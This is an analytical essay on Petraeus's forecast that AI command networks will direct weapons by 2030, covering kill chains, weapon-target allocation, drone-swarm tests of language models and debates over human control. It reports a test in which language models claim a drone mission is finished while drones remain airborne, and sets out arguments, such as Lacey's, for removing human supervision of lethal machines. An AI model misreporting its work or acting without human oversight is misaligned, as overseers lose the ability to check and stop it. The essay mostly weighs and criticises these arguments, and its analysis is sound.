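# Petraeus's forecast that AI networks will direct battlefield weapons by 2030

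## What Petraeus predicted and what would make it true

David Petraeus, a retired American general and former director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), predicted in 2026 that armed forces would begin to let artificial intelligence (AI) run part of a battle by 2030. He expects commanders to work with AI staff officers. These would be AI agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. They would combine intelligence, draft plans and track the battle, as a commander's human staff does now. He also expects "autonomous systems of autonomous systems", meaning a command network of software that gathers data from many sensors and assigns tasks to many machines, some of them armed.

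Official American plans point the same way. The Pentagon's "AI-first" approach covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The Pentagon also plans to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) by October 2027. Petraeus praised the new command but wants the country to move much faster, as Livingstone reported in *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war* (2026). These plans make the general direction fairly clear, but not how much authority the software will hold or how soon. Petraeus's own words are less precise than the headlines on both points.

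### Where the forecast comes from

Many readers will have seen the forecast in *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026), published on 9 October by the technology news site TechSpot. The article links to a story in The Independent and combines two separate interviews. The 2030 date comes from one interview, and the description of software directing weapons comes from the other.

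The 2030 date comes from Petraeus's interview on *Forecast 2050*, a Nebular podcast about the next 25 years. Its host is Finn Murphy, a general partner at Nebular, a venture capital firm in New York. "Just four years from now, we will have autonomous systems," Petraeus told Murphy. He also predicted "the beginning of autonomous systems of autonomous systems", and then AI agents, "so you'll have agentic AI staff officers". He predicted autonomous systems and AI staff officers without qualification, but only the beginning of networks of autonomous systems. In the quoted sentence, he didn't mention weapons or say which decisions a person would still make.

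The part of the forecast about weapons comes from an interview with CNBC, the American business channel, at the end of May 2026. In TechSpot's summary, Petraeus described autonomous sensors that collect battlefield data and relay it to a central command system, which then directs weapons with little or no human involvement. The phrase about human involvement is TechSpot's paraphrase, and no year is attached to it. The most striking form of the forecast, that AI networks will direct weapons with hardly any human input by 2030, therefore combines claims from two sets of remarks. Petraeus may well believe the combined claim, but he does not commit himself to it in either set of remarks as TechSpot reports them.

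Petraeus gave more detail in September, when he told the news agency RBC-Ukraine that the world was not far from autonomous systems of autonomous systems fighting one another, with agentic AI in effect giving the directions. According to InternetUA's *Екс-директор ЦРУ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview, he used air defence as an example. In his example, software combines all the sensors into one accurate picture of the sky, and a battle-management system runs by itself. A person watches what is coming in and what needs protecting, and tells the machine which threat to deal with next. He expected the same on the ground. This is much milder than "little or no human involvement", because a person still assigns the tasks, though at great speed.

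Petraeus's claims were again milder at a summit in New Delhi on 23 October. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Sees AI Agents Combining Sensors for Air Defense* (2026) reports that he described agents as software aides, several of which might help a commander at once, for instance by combining radar and acoustic sensor readings. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, which hosted the event, reported a hypothetical case in which an agent chooses the interceptor drone to send against an incoming drone. It also reported that he called current experiments early and raised ethical concerns about greater autonomy. He gave no timetable, so the only source for the 2030 date is one sentence in a podcast.

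According to TechSpot, Petraeus has said that autonomous systems could soon work together in units the size of a platoon or a battalion, sharing information and coordinating without human intervention. A platoon is a few dozen soldiers and a battalion several hundred, so a "beginning" on this scale would mean tens or hundreds of machines, far short of a whole army. He also expects the change to owe something to recursive learning, meaning that a model makes itself better by drawing on data it has produced and on its own methods. TechSpot doesn't explain how a military system would do this or how anyone would test it, but neither AI staff officers nor command networks need recursive learning to exist. If it did arrive, it would speed up the change, but it would also make testing harder, because the system would keep changing after it passed its trials.

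### Petraeus and his interests

Petraeus commanded the multinational force in Iraq and then US Central Command, which is responsible for American operations in the Middle East. He directed the CIA from September 2011 to November 2012. He is also senior vice-president of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, and discusses the shift from remotely piloted to autonomous systems in RUSI's *Episode 128*, a podcast of September 2026. He has run some of the largest military staffs of the century, so he is unusually well qualified to judge the part of the forecast that depends on what staff officers do. His career gives him no special knowledge of when AI agents will be reliable enough to take over that work.

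Petraeus now works in finance. Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025), a panel transcript, lists him as a partner at the investment firm KKR, chairman of its Global Institute and chairman of KKR Middle East. His views on war are part of that business. Mauldin Economics, an investment newsletter, promoted an interview with him partly for his comments on how geopolitical analysis informs KKR's investing themes. The audiences for his forecast also include investors. Murphy funds young companies, and many of CNBC's viewers are investors. CNBC's May interview covered defence investment as well as drones.

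Petraeus's firm may gain when capital moves into defence technology, which gives him a reason to describe the coming change as large and near. His 2030 date therefore deserves somewhat more doubt than the direction of his forecast, because investors are more likely to act on a change they expect soon. This incentive is not evidence that the forecast is wrong, and the remarks quoted here do not promote any particular company or product.

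Some of his public argument also doesn't fit the idea that he is a salesman. The White House asked Congress for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in the 2027 budget, an increase of about 24,000 per cent on the year before. Petraeus and his co-author Isaac Flanagan responded in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that the Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake. According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary, they argued that hardware is wasted without doctrine, trained units and maintenance, and that a drone lacking those things is "an asset on a spreadsheet". This is only limited evidence in his favour, because they were objecting to what the money would leave out, and the argument that drones alone are not enough is compatible with the interests of an investor in military software. Petraeus and Flanagan's essay in Foreign Affairs, which Hvylya summarised, likewise treats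 autonomy as a problem of designing command.

Much of what Petraeus says about autonomous warfare is advocacy, and in places it is hard to tell whether he is predicting what armed forces will do or urging them to do it. According to UK Defence Journal, he warned the House of Lords on 1 September 2026 that Western militaries have no adequate defence against the autonomous drone swarms that could emerge. He also said that political leaders would have to challenge old assumptions and that procurement would have to keep pace with technology. TechSpot reports that he thinks the United States has yet to make some of the institutional changes that the transition to autonomous warfare requires.

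### Staffs, kill chains and the loop

The commander of a large force cannot read every report or write every order, so a staff does this work. Its officers work in sections, including intelligence, operations and supply. When a new task arrives, the commander issues a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end, called the commander's intent, to guide subordinates in situations their orders don't cover. The intelligence section works out what forces the enemy has and how it might use them. Planners then write several possible plans, called courses of action, and compare them, often by working through the enemy's likely responses on a map. The commander picks one, and the staff turns it into orders. Once the fighting starts, officers work in shifts, logging reports and flagging any departures from the plan.

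Most of this is reading, writing and comparing, which makes it natural work for a language model. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces the American staff system back 200 years to Napoleon and judges it too slow for modern war. CSIS wants smaller staffs in which AI fuses intelligence, refines threat assessments and recommends actions. Petraeus puts the appeal in terms of stamina. TechSpot quotes him on "generic artificial intelligence staff officers" who need no sleep, food or rest. ("Generic" may be a mishearing of "agentic", the word he used on the podcast.)

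A staff plans the whole battle, while the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. If a surveillance drone films a lorry behind the front, an analyst has to establish that it is a military vehicle and fix its position. Someone keeps it in view while a headquarters decides whether it is worth attacking, whether the attack would be lawful and which weapon is free. A gun fires, and the drone looks again to see whether the lorry is still there. Each handover is a message or a call between people, and the lorry can drive away in the meantime. Modern forces want to break up this fixed sequence. DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026), a US military news report from an Army conference, describes a shift from the linear kill chain to a "network kill web". In such a web, many sensors can pass targets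 to whichever weapon is best placed. In Petraeus's forecast, the command network would match the targets to the weapons.

Software can enter the kill chain in two ways. A decision-support system recommends targets or plans and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The difference depends on the whole chain, not just the weapon. If a command network picks a target and sends the coordinates to an old rocket launcher that fires at once, the network and launcher together are an autonomous weapon system, even though the launcher contains no AI, because no person acted after somebody switched them on. A sophisticated drone that waits for a person's clearance before it attacks is not one. A command network could therefore be either kind of system, and turning a decision-support system into an autonomous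 weapon system might only require removing an approval step from the software.

Military writers describe human control over a weapon in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can only supervise and veto, and a human out of the loop has no part once the system is activated. Petraeus's descriptions have moved toward less human control. In an interview published by the Jackson School of International Studies (2024), he described an unmanned system that carries out the engagement "once the human clears it to do so", which puts the human in the loop. In July 2025 he told the Aspen Security Forum that the human in the loop would become the human on the loop, and he repeated the phrase in New Delhi. He has also described experiments that go further. InternetUA reported that in these experiments an operator launches the weapon, which then proceeds to its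 target without further human intervention.

Official American statements remain cautious. TechSpot quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that people will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper has confirmed that his command uses AI to sift large amounts of data, but has not given details of the applications.

### Three readings of the forecast

On the weak reading, agents draft plans and a person decides whether to attack. An agent might read the night's intelligence reports, propose three courses of action and write the orders for whichever one the commander chooses. It might also decide smaller matters itself, such as which report to follow up first. Military Strategy Magazine defines "agentic staff processing" roughly this way, as machines autonomously making staff decisions in pursuit of an objective, though its article casts doubt on whether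 language models are ready for the work. Major General John Cogbill, who commands the US Army's 11th Airborne Division, set the same limit at the conference that DVIDS covered, where he called AI a great tool but said "it cannot replace the command responsibility".

The weak reading comes true if, in 2030, agents do named staff jobs every day during operations in a working headquarters of a brigade or larger unit. The best evidence would come from an army's published doctrine and its tables of the posts in each headquarters. If a planning cell has lost half its officers and the doctrine assigns their tasks to agents, then AI staff officers exist in a meaningful sense. An officer asking a chatbot to tidy up a briefing would not count as evidence, nor would a contract to supply chatbots to every headquarters in the force.

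In the middle reading, a network runs groups of machines within limits that a commander has set. The commander decides what the machines may attack, in which area and for how long. The network assigns tasks to the machines and reassigns them when the enemy shoots some machines down. Some versions would require a person's approval before every shot, but others would not, particularly in air defence, where an incoming drone leaves little time to ask. Petraeus's September example, in which a person tells the machine to deal with one threat and then another, fits this reading.

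On this reading, the forecast would come true if a military used such a network in combat by 2030, with several kinds of machine, some of them armed, and far fewer operators than machines. A demonstration on a test range would not be enough, nor would a single automatic gun. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, can already detect an incoming missile and fire at it unaided, but it is one weapon defending one ship, whereas the network would coordinate many machines. An outside observer could look for the ratio of operators to machines, and for reports of a network reassigning a lost drone's task during an operation without human instruction.

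On the strong reading, the network decides what is worth attacking and assigns weapons across a whole battle, and nobody approves each strike. The case for building such a network is speed. An article in Small Wars Journal imagines a war between militaries equipped with artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work. It argues that the side that slows down to let humans intervene would lose its forces almost at once. Even in that scenario, humans still decide to start the war. Petraeus has been wary of giving AI this much control. If technology is allowed "to start making big decisions on its own", he once said in an interview quoted in Axios' *Automated war*, "we might be doomed by technological advances".

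The strong reading would be confirmed by a credible record of a campaign, lasting days and covering the area of more than one unit, in which a network selected varied targets (vehicles, troops, headquarters) and attacked them without individual approval. Such a record might come from an official inquiry or leaked logs, since armed forces have little reason to volunteer it. Even if a network requires an operator to approve every strike, the operator may face hundreds of recommendations and approve them all. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, can make human approval a formality. To tell whether that had happened, one would need to know how long operators spent on each target and how often they refused approval.

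Petraeus's words fit the middle reading best. AI staff officers alone would satisfy only the weak reading, and he plainly expects more than that. The strong reading rests largely on TechSpot's phrase about little or no human involvement, and his September and October remarks count against it because they describe a person watching and directing. Readers who take the headline at face value will probably still picture the strong version.

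The words "beginning" and "we" in the podcast sentence affect how hard the forecast is to meet. Because of "beginning", a single battalion with one working network in 2030 would arguably satisfy it, which is much easier to achieve than a change in how armies in general fight. If "we" means the United States, a Ukrainian or British network would not count. But TechSpot reported that Petraeus also told interviewers Britain could be positioned to lead, because its force is smaller, its defence ministry more centralised and its budget weighted more towards unmanned systems. It therefore seems fairer to count a network in any country's armed forces.

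## How an AI command network would work, and the case for building one

A command network of the kind Petraeus describes has to sense the battlefield, combine the reports into one picture, identify targets, assign weapons to them, attack, and assess the result. Engineers have worked for decades on matching weapons to targets, and the mathematics doesn't require AI. The newer parts are programs that recognise objects in pictures and language-model agents that could turn a commander's wishes into tasks for machines.

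### From sensor to strike

Suppose an enemy howitzer fires from behind a wood. Microphones pick up the shot, a radar traces the shell back to roughly where it came from, and ten minutes later a drone photographs a long shape under a net. Each report includes a position, a time and a margin of error. Fusion software must determine whether the three reports describe one object or several, and then combine the positions, giving more weight to the more precise sensors. If the radar is typically wrong by 100 metres and the drone by 20, the standard method gives the drone's estimate 25 times as much weight, because the weight falls with the square of the error. A radar estimate 90 metres from the drone's then moves the combined position by only three or four metres.

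Averaging sensor reports is easier than working out which ones describe the same target. If the software merges two howitzers into one, the network will send too few weapons, and if it splits one into two, it will waste some on an empty field. Petraeus takes this step for granted in his air-defence example. On the ground, trees, buildings and civilian traffic make it harder.

Next the software has to identify the object under the net. An image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures, outputs a label and a confidence score, such as "howitzer, 0.87". In a collection from the Modern War Institute (2025), a research centre at the US Army's academy at West Point, Jules Hurst warns that such programs are reliable only in conditions that match their training. He cites a 2019 paper on a Google algorithm that easily recognised vehicles driving on a road but made bad mistakes once the vehicles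 had flipped over. Image recognition has improved since then, but battlefields still contain things that are rare in training data, such as burnt-out vehicles, decoys and captured equipment with new markings.

Hurst would let identification software run unsupervised only where a mistake does little harm compared with the benefit, where someone can undo the harm, or where an operator can limit the risk. A spam filter meets this test, but a naval mine that has to tell enemy warships from other vessels is much harder to justify. He thinks many countries would use such a mine only if its error rate were exceedingly small. A network that attacks howitzers is more like the mine.

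Once the network has identified a target, it selects a weapon. If a human is in the loop, it waits for approval before sending the weapon the coordinates. After the strike, a sensor scans the target again, and the software updates the picture to show the howitzer as destroyed, damaged or apparently untouched. Assessing the damage means repeating the identification under worse conditions, because smoke hides the target and a wreck can look much like a working gun.

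### Which weapon for which target

Assigning weapons is the step at which a network most literally directs them. The textbook version of the problem, which *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) sets out in slightly different letters, is to choose the whole numbers $x_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_i V_i \prod_j (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $V_i$ is the value of target $i$, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one weapon of type $j$ destroys target $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of weapons of type $j$ that the network sends to target $i$. The network can send no more weapons of each type than it has. Since $1 - p_{ij}$ is the chance that a single weapon fails, the product is the chance that every weapon sent to the target fails, assuming the weapons succeed or fail independently. Multiplying by $V_i$ gives the target's expected surviving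 value, and the sum adds these values across all targets.

Suppose a network has three identical drones and two targets, worth 10 and 6, and each drone has a 0.6 chance of destroying the target it attacks. If the network uses all three drones, it can divide them between the targets in four ways.

| Drones on the target worth 10 | Drones on the target worth 6 | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|---|
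| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.4³ + 6 = 6.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.4 = 4.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.4² = 4.96 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 6 × 0.4³ = 10.38 |

The best plan sends two drones to the first target and one to the second, which leaves an expected 4.0 of the original 16.

Anyone can check four options by hand, but the number grows quickly. With 20 different drones and ten targets, and the choice of keeping any drone at home, there are about 670 billion billion possible assignments. The problem is NP-complete (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, *Distributed Marginal Return*, 2026), which in practice means that nobody has a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Planners therefore use shortcuts. A common one assigns weapons one at a time, each to the target where it removes the most expected value. In the example, the first drone removes 6.0 by attacking the first target. The next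 would remove 3.6 from the second target but only 2.4 from the first, so it attacks the second. The last drone does best by attacking the first target again. Here the shortcut finds the best plan, and in general it comes close.

A network can do better still by sending one drone to each target, assessing the results, and only then sending the third drone to the more valuable survivor. The expected surviving value falls from 4.0 to about 3.1, because the third drone never attacks a destroyed target while the other is intact. This works only if the assessment is accurate and the surviving target is still there when the third drone arrives.

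Before any of this arithmetic can be done, somebody has to decide that one target is worth 10 and another 6, and which kinds of object may go on the list. The formula also has no term for mistaken identity. If the object worth 10 is really a bus full of evacuees, the plan still sends two drones, which have an 84 per cent chance of destroying it, and the result counts as 8.4 points of success. If the software is only 50 per cent sure of the first target, and its value is cut to 5 to reflect that doubt, the best plan still attacks the bus, but with one drone instead of two. Engineers could add a penalty for harm to civilians, but a person would have to decide how large it should be.

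### One planner or many

The calculation can run in one place or be spread over the machines. Under central control, every sensor reports to one planner, which gives each machine its task. Europhysics News (2026) says this design behaves predictably and is good at finding the best overall plan. But the planner can handle only so much data, and a missile that hits the headquarters, or a jammer between the headquarters and the front, could stop the whole network.

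An older article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes three alternatives. In a hierarchy, some machines act as squad leaders and answer to controllers above them. Machines can also coordinate by consensus, using votes or auctions. In the loosest design, each machine only reacts to the others, like an animal in a swarm.

Mammadov and colleagues, two of whom work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, use an auction to assign weapons to targets. Each machine has data only on its own weapons and a shared list of targets and their values. It bids the amount by which its weapon would reduce a target's expected value, and its neighbours pass the bid on until all the machines have the same list of winners. Several bids can win at the same time if they don't conflict. The method keeps messages to a minimum because an enemy can find a machine by its radio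 emissions.

An auction still needs working communication links. If jamming isolates all three drones in the example above, each one separately calculates that attacking the first target offers the largest gain. All three attack it, and the expected surviving value rises from 4.0 to 6.64. Scaling to large swarms is another difficulty. Europhysics News calls it one of the hardest problems for decentralised systems in practice, because many machines reacting to one another can behave in chaotic ways that nobody planned.

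A machine that loses its link acts on what people loaded into it before launch. It might turn back, hold its position, keep searching or attack. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute describes one such case in an article for the Modern War Institute. A unit sends drones to look for enemy equipment on a ranked list, in areas that planners picked beforehand, and jamming soon cuts the drones off. Each drone then follows the key tasks in the commander's intent. It flies to the areas in turn, navigating without satellites by tracking its own movement and mapping the ground, and scans its video for anything on the list. When it finds a match, it estimates the coordinates and flies back towards the place where it lost contact until it can report.

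Corbett's drones never fire, although other units probably will once they have the coordinates. In July 2025, he thought the necessary technologies all existed but no single military system combined them. His design could work in a command network with a human in the loop, because the drone reports back to a person, who makes the decision. But the process is slow, so the howitzer may have moved by the time the report arrives.

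Running the software on many machines does not necessarily decentralise judgement. In the Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy’s Complaint*, Theo Lipsky asks whether an army whose commanders all rely on AI has only moved its centre of control from the top into an imperfect model. If 40 battalions use copies of one agent, a flaw in it could lead them all to make the same mistake on the same day. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) argue in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that a network that shows senior leaders every squad tempts them to direct the squads themselves and bypass the staff who should advise them.

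### From a commander's words to tasks for machines

An AI staff officer in the network would write the tasks that Corbett's drones fall back on. A commander might say, "Find the guns that are shelling the bridge, stay west of the river, and don't attack anything near the village." The agent would have to turn that into search areas, a boundary line, a no-attack zone and a list of drones with enough battery. It should also ask what distance the commander means by "near".

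*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of agent on civil missions by giving six language models control of ten simulated drones. Each model reads the mission in plain language, looks up which drones and sensors are available, and sends a command such as "take off" through a software tool. It then checks the drones' positions and battery levels and chooses the next step. A separate controller checks for typical errors, such as a model reporting the mission finished while a drone is still in the air, and prompts the model to check again.

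Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and the mission. GLM 4.7, a Chinese model, covered a rectangular area in all ten runs when it had a planning tool and in seven without it. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 succeeded in only two of ten runs with the tool, often because it sent the drones to the right places but failed to land them and switch them off. It succeeded in all ten without the tool, but the researchers had set a much easier standard for success in that version of the test. Flying in a star formation was harder, and the best model succeeded in six of ten runs.

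The test most relevant to weapons involved watering a field. The drones had to collect readings from ground sensors, and the agent had to turn on the irrigation if the average humidity was too low or the average temperature too high. GPT 5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 each collected every reading in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. GPT tended to water when it should not have, and DeepSeek tended not to water when it should have. A commander's limits on attacks also take the form "act only if", and the equivalent errors would be an unauthorised strike and a missed target. These models date from late 2025, and the best agents a year later would probably do much better, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model that gathers the facts correctly will also apply a simple rule to them correctly.

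A more cautious design gives the language model less to do. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, use a small model only to translate a spoken order into a fixed format that contains the action, the drone or team addressed, any details, and a confidence score. Conventional planning software does the rest. The system acts at once if the score is high, and prompts the operator to confirm the order if the score is middling or repeat it if the score is low. Critical orders such as "abort" need confirmation whatever the score.

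With clear audio, the system got both the action and the addressee right in about 70 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent before the researchers added rules for words that sound alike. The speech software had been writing "two" as "too" and "red" as "read". With background noise, the figure was 63 per cent. Typed orders would avoid most of these errors. The narrower design seems better suited to weapons, because the operator can read the translated order before it is carried out. But it would not provide the AI staff officers Petraeus envisions, which are supposed to combine intelligence and rewrite plans as the battle changes.

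### The case that Petraeus and Flanagan make

Petraeus and Flanagan argue for such networks most fully in their March 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which the website QOSHE reproduces as *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026). They expect "autonomy from launch", in which formations of machines coordinate with one another, adapt to events and choose among authorised actions even when they have lost contact with people. While the links held, humans would watch the mission and could redirect or abort it. This is the middle reading of the forecast. Petraeus and Flanagan say that such autonomy exists today only "in fledgling form", and they give no year for its arrival.

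In their account, the commander does most of the work before the battle, specifying the permitted targets, boundaries, time limit, prohibited actions and conditions for aborting. In one example, machines may attack armoured vehicles moving through a defined corridor but need a person's confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. People would also still decide when to escalate and whether a strike serves the political aim of the war. The case for delegating the rest depends on four premises, some stronger than others.

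**Jamming cuts the links between operators and machines.** The fighting in Ukraine shows this clearly, and a drone that becomes useless when it loses its pilot is a poor weapon there. Autonomy is one remedy, but there are others. Corbett mentions drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't block. Petraeus and Flanagan themselves describe a Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 in which people controlled all the machines remotely and lost none to jamming, thanks to careful planning and disciplined communications. CNAS (2021), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, proposed a broader answer called "degradation dominance". The aim is to operate well enough with damaged systems while doing similar damage to the enemy's.

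The premise also supports a smarter drone better than it supports a command network. A jammer that cuts a drone off from its pilot may also cut it off from other drones, and machines that can't communicate can't coordinate, like the three isolated drones that all attack one target. Short links between neighbouring machines are harder to jam than a long link to the rear, so some coordination could survive. How much would survive matters greatly for the forecast, because "autonomous systems of autonomous systems" have to communicate with one another.

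**Machines decide faster than people.** This is obviously true of calculation. Petraeus and Flanagan want to shorten the time it takes for staff to prepare options, a commander to choose one and subordinates to pass orders to the pilots. How much that helps depends on what else takes time. If a drone has to fly ten kilometres to its target at 100 kilometres an hour, the flight takes six minutes, so eliminating a one-minute approval saves a seventh of the total. But if an enemy drone appears three kilometres away, approaching at 180 kilometres an hour, it arrives in one minute, and the same approval leaves no time to respond.

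Speed is therefore a strong argument for autonomy in air defence, but a much weaker one for planned attacks on stationary targets. Waiting even helped in the three-drone example, because looking before the last shot reduced the expected surviving value. Simonetti and Tripodi made a similar distinction in 2020. They expected automation to make observing, interpreting and acting much faster, but thought deciding what to do would still need human judgement and experience.

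**Human pilots limit the number of machines.** If every machine needs a pilot, a formation of 300 drones needs 300 pilots. Petraeus and Flanagan imply this limit more than they state it. They contrast the Kharkiv assault, where pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their actions by hand, with a future in which commanders mass machines into formations as large as a battalion.

Drones that fly themselves still need people to review their decisions. In a hypothetical force of 300 such drones, each refers one decision to a human every ten minutes, for a total of 30 decisions a minute. If each review takes one minute, 30 reviewers have to work without a pause. With only 20 reviewers, the backlog grows by ten decisions a minute and reaches 600 after an hour. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each decision instead, ten people can keep up, but they will check very little.

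The same numbers can also support keeping some human approvals. Letting the drones fly themselves has already cut the human workforce from 300 to 30, with a person still approving every decision. If the commander's limits settle nine cases out of ten in advance, three reviewers can handle the rest and spend a full minute on each. Removing those last approvals would save little more labour, so a force needs a better reason to do it than a shortage of people.

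Petraeus and Flanagan write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, explain how this might happen. Sensors and autonomous machines present people with decisions faster than they can make them, creating a bottleneck. Under pressure, people may approve decisions in bundles, accept the machine's recommendations without proper scrutiny, or change the settings so that fewer cases reach them. The force then has a human in the loop only on paper, and has lost both speed and control. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an article in The Cipher Brief, likewise argues that human review guarantees defeat in some military settings.

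Hill and Gerras give a convincing account of what overloaded people do, but it doesn't follow that requiring approval in itself loses wars. A force can also clear the bottleneck by sending people fewer and better-chosen questions, as Petraeus and Flanagan's preset limits would do. Their own hospital rule makes a machine wait for approval. If waiting always meant defeat, an enemy could win by putting its launchers next to schools. Their slogan is less believable than the narrower claim they defend in detail, which is that a side that waits for approval of every strike, including routine ones, will be at a disadvantage in fast fighting.

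They also warn that if one side's machines attack at full speed and the other side's automatic defences respond, the two could be in a much larger fight within minutes, though no commander intended it. Pausing for a human decision slows a force somewhat in a war that is already under way, but in a crisis it may prevent the war.

### Would a human on the loop mean defeat?

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes further than Petraeus and Flanagan, who would keep people on the loop, able to watch and abort. In *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), his Small Wars Journal article about a war between militaries with artificial general intelligence (AGI), he argues that after 2030 any country that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose.

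Petraeus imagines agents at every level of command, some on distant computers and others travelling with the swarms in case communications fail. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 at the first target, tactical agents reassign some of the survivors. If the enemy destroys the whole swarm, an agent higher up sends drones from elsewhere, and agents higher still may abandon a theatre. All of them work from the commander's intent, which people and AI would write together before the war and test in thousands of simulations. It would probably run to tens of thousands of pages, and the human commander would give no other orders once the fighting started.

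Lacey's argument depends on AGI, as he says at the start. He later claims that a delay of decades would make little difference, because the American military could train a warfighting version on its own exercises and simulations. He doesn't show that this would work. Data from exercises would reflect how American forces and their stand-in enemies behave, and a real enemy would have strong reasons to behave differently.

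The best reply to Lacey is that a supervisor on the loop, who holds a veto, slows nothing down until he or she intervenes. The veto therefore causes delay only when someone thinks the machines have gone wrong, and in some of those cases carrying on would do more harm than stopping. Lacey concedes that AGI systems might be brittle and collapse when they meet something outside their training data. If that is a real possibility, being able to stop its machines gives a force an advantage.

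Lacey could answer that no supervisor would notice the error in time in a battle between millions of agents. That is probably right at the speeds he imagines, but it is just as much of a problem for his last order. A commander who read 20,000 pages at two minutes a page would need about 17 working weeks, and would then have to foresee how the agents might misread any of them. Lacey's scenario belongs to the strong reading of the forecast, and his case for it is weaker than Petraeus and Flanagan's case for the middle reading.

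### Whether software can exercise command

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen reject machine command altogether. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), they argue that decisions in war need abduction, which is reasoning from odd or incomplete facts to the explanation that best accounts for them. Machine learning instead uses induction, generalising from past examples. Hunter and Bowen say that neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction, so the limits of AI in command, both tactical and strategic, are permanent.

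Suppose an intelligence officer learns that the enemy has moved bridging equipment to a quiet stretch of river. The enemy may be planning to cross there, it may be pretending to, or it may just have needed somewhere to put the equipment. Past cases help only a little, because the enemy knows them too and can use them to deceive. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an old story it calls apocryphal, which makes fun of relying on past data. Officials fed all their data on the Vietnam War into a computer and asked when they would win. When they came back after the weekend, the computer had answered that they won in 1965.

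The most serious objection to Hunter and Bowen is that how a model learns does not determine what it can do afterwards. A language model learns from past text, but given the facts about the bridging equipment, it can list possible explanations and suggest what evidence would tell them apart. That is abduction in practice, whatever happens inside the model. Hunter and Bowen wrote about "narrow" AI and, in a note, dismissed general AI as science fiction. Agents that form a plan, test it with tools and revise it have made the distinction between narrow and general AI much less useful than it was in 2023. The claim that AI can never do abduction now looks wrong.

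A weaker version of their argument still holds. An agent can offer explanations, but a commander needs to know how often it picks the right one against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and ordinary testing doesn't measure that well. According to *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, reliability scores work for AI that classifies objects or summarises reports, but less well for AI that writes plans or predicts what an enemy will do. This uncertainty is tolerable under the weak reading of the forecast, because a person still chooses among the agent's suggestions.

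Hunter and Bowen also object to the idea that commanders can keep the important judgements and leave the targeting to machines. In *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, an interview on the Angry Planet podcast, they stressed that choosing what to target is a command decision. The assignment formula represents that decision as $V_i$, the value of each target. A commander can set the values in advance, as Petraeus and Flanagan propose, but they go out of date. The commander's own troops may need a bridge in the afternoon that was worth destroying in the morning. The network will keep attacking it unless somebody changes the value or the agent can interpret the plan well enough to flag the value for review.

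Their objection is weakest in air defence, because defenders don't need to understand the enemy's intentions to know that an attack drone heading for a power station is always worth stopping.

### Fast strikes and long campaigns

Even if all four of Petraeus and Flanagan's premises hold and a network wins most of the engagements it fights, its owner may not win the war. Their own essay explains results in Vietnam and Iraq by strategy, not by how quickly anyone approved a strike. They say that the United States spent 13 years trying to wear down its enemies in Vietnam before it changed its strategy in late 1968, too late to keep public support. In Iraq, they credit a change from clearing areas and leaving to clearing, holding and rebuilding them with helping to cut violence by nearly 90 per cent in 18 months, though Petraeus led that campaign and so isn't a neutral source on it.

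The benefits of speed can still accumulate over a campaign. A launcher destroyed on the first day can't fire on the second, and an enemy who loses many launchers early has fewer chances to recover. Petraeus and Flanagan also expect fast formations to exploit openings that close before a slower force could react. But a faster force uses up its weapons sooner. A stock of 9,000 attack drones lasts 30 days at 300 a day but only ten at 900. If the faster attack hasn't decided the war by the tenth day, the force has to wait for its factories to make more. Lacey accepts that the loser of his first great battle may refuse to give up, and that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either has won, which would return the war to soldiers on the ground.

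Fast targeting also does little to help a commander judge whether the targets matter. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), American forces used AI to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Nobody could tell from that figure whether the strikes would change what Iran's leaders did. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that spreading AI through every level of war makes human understanding of the strategic situation more important, because machines can't reliably supply it.

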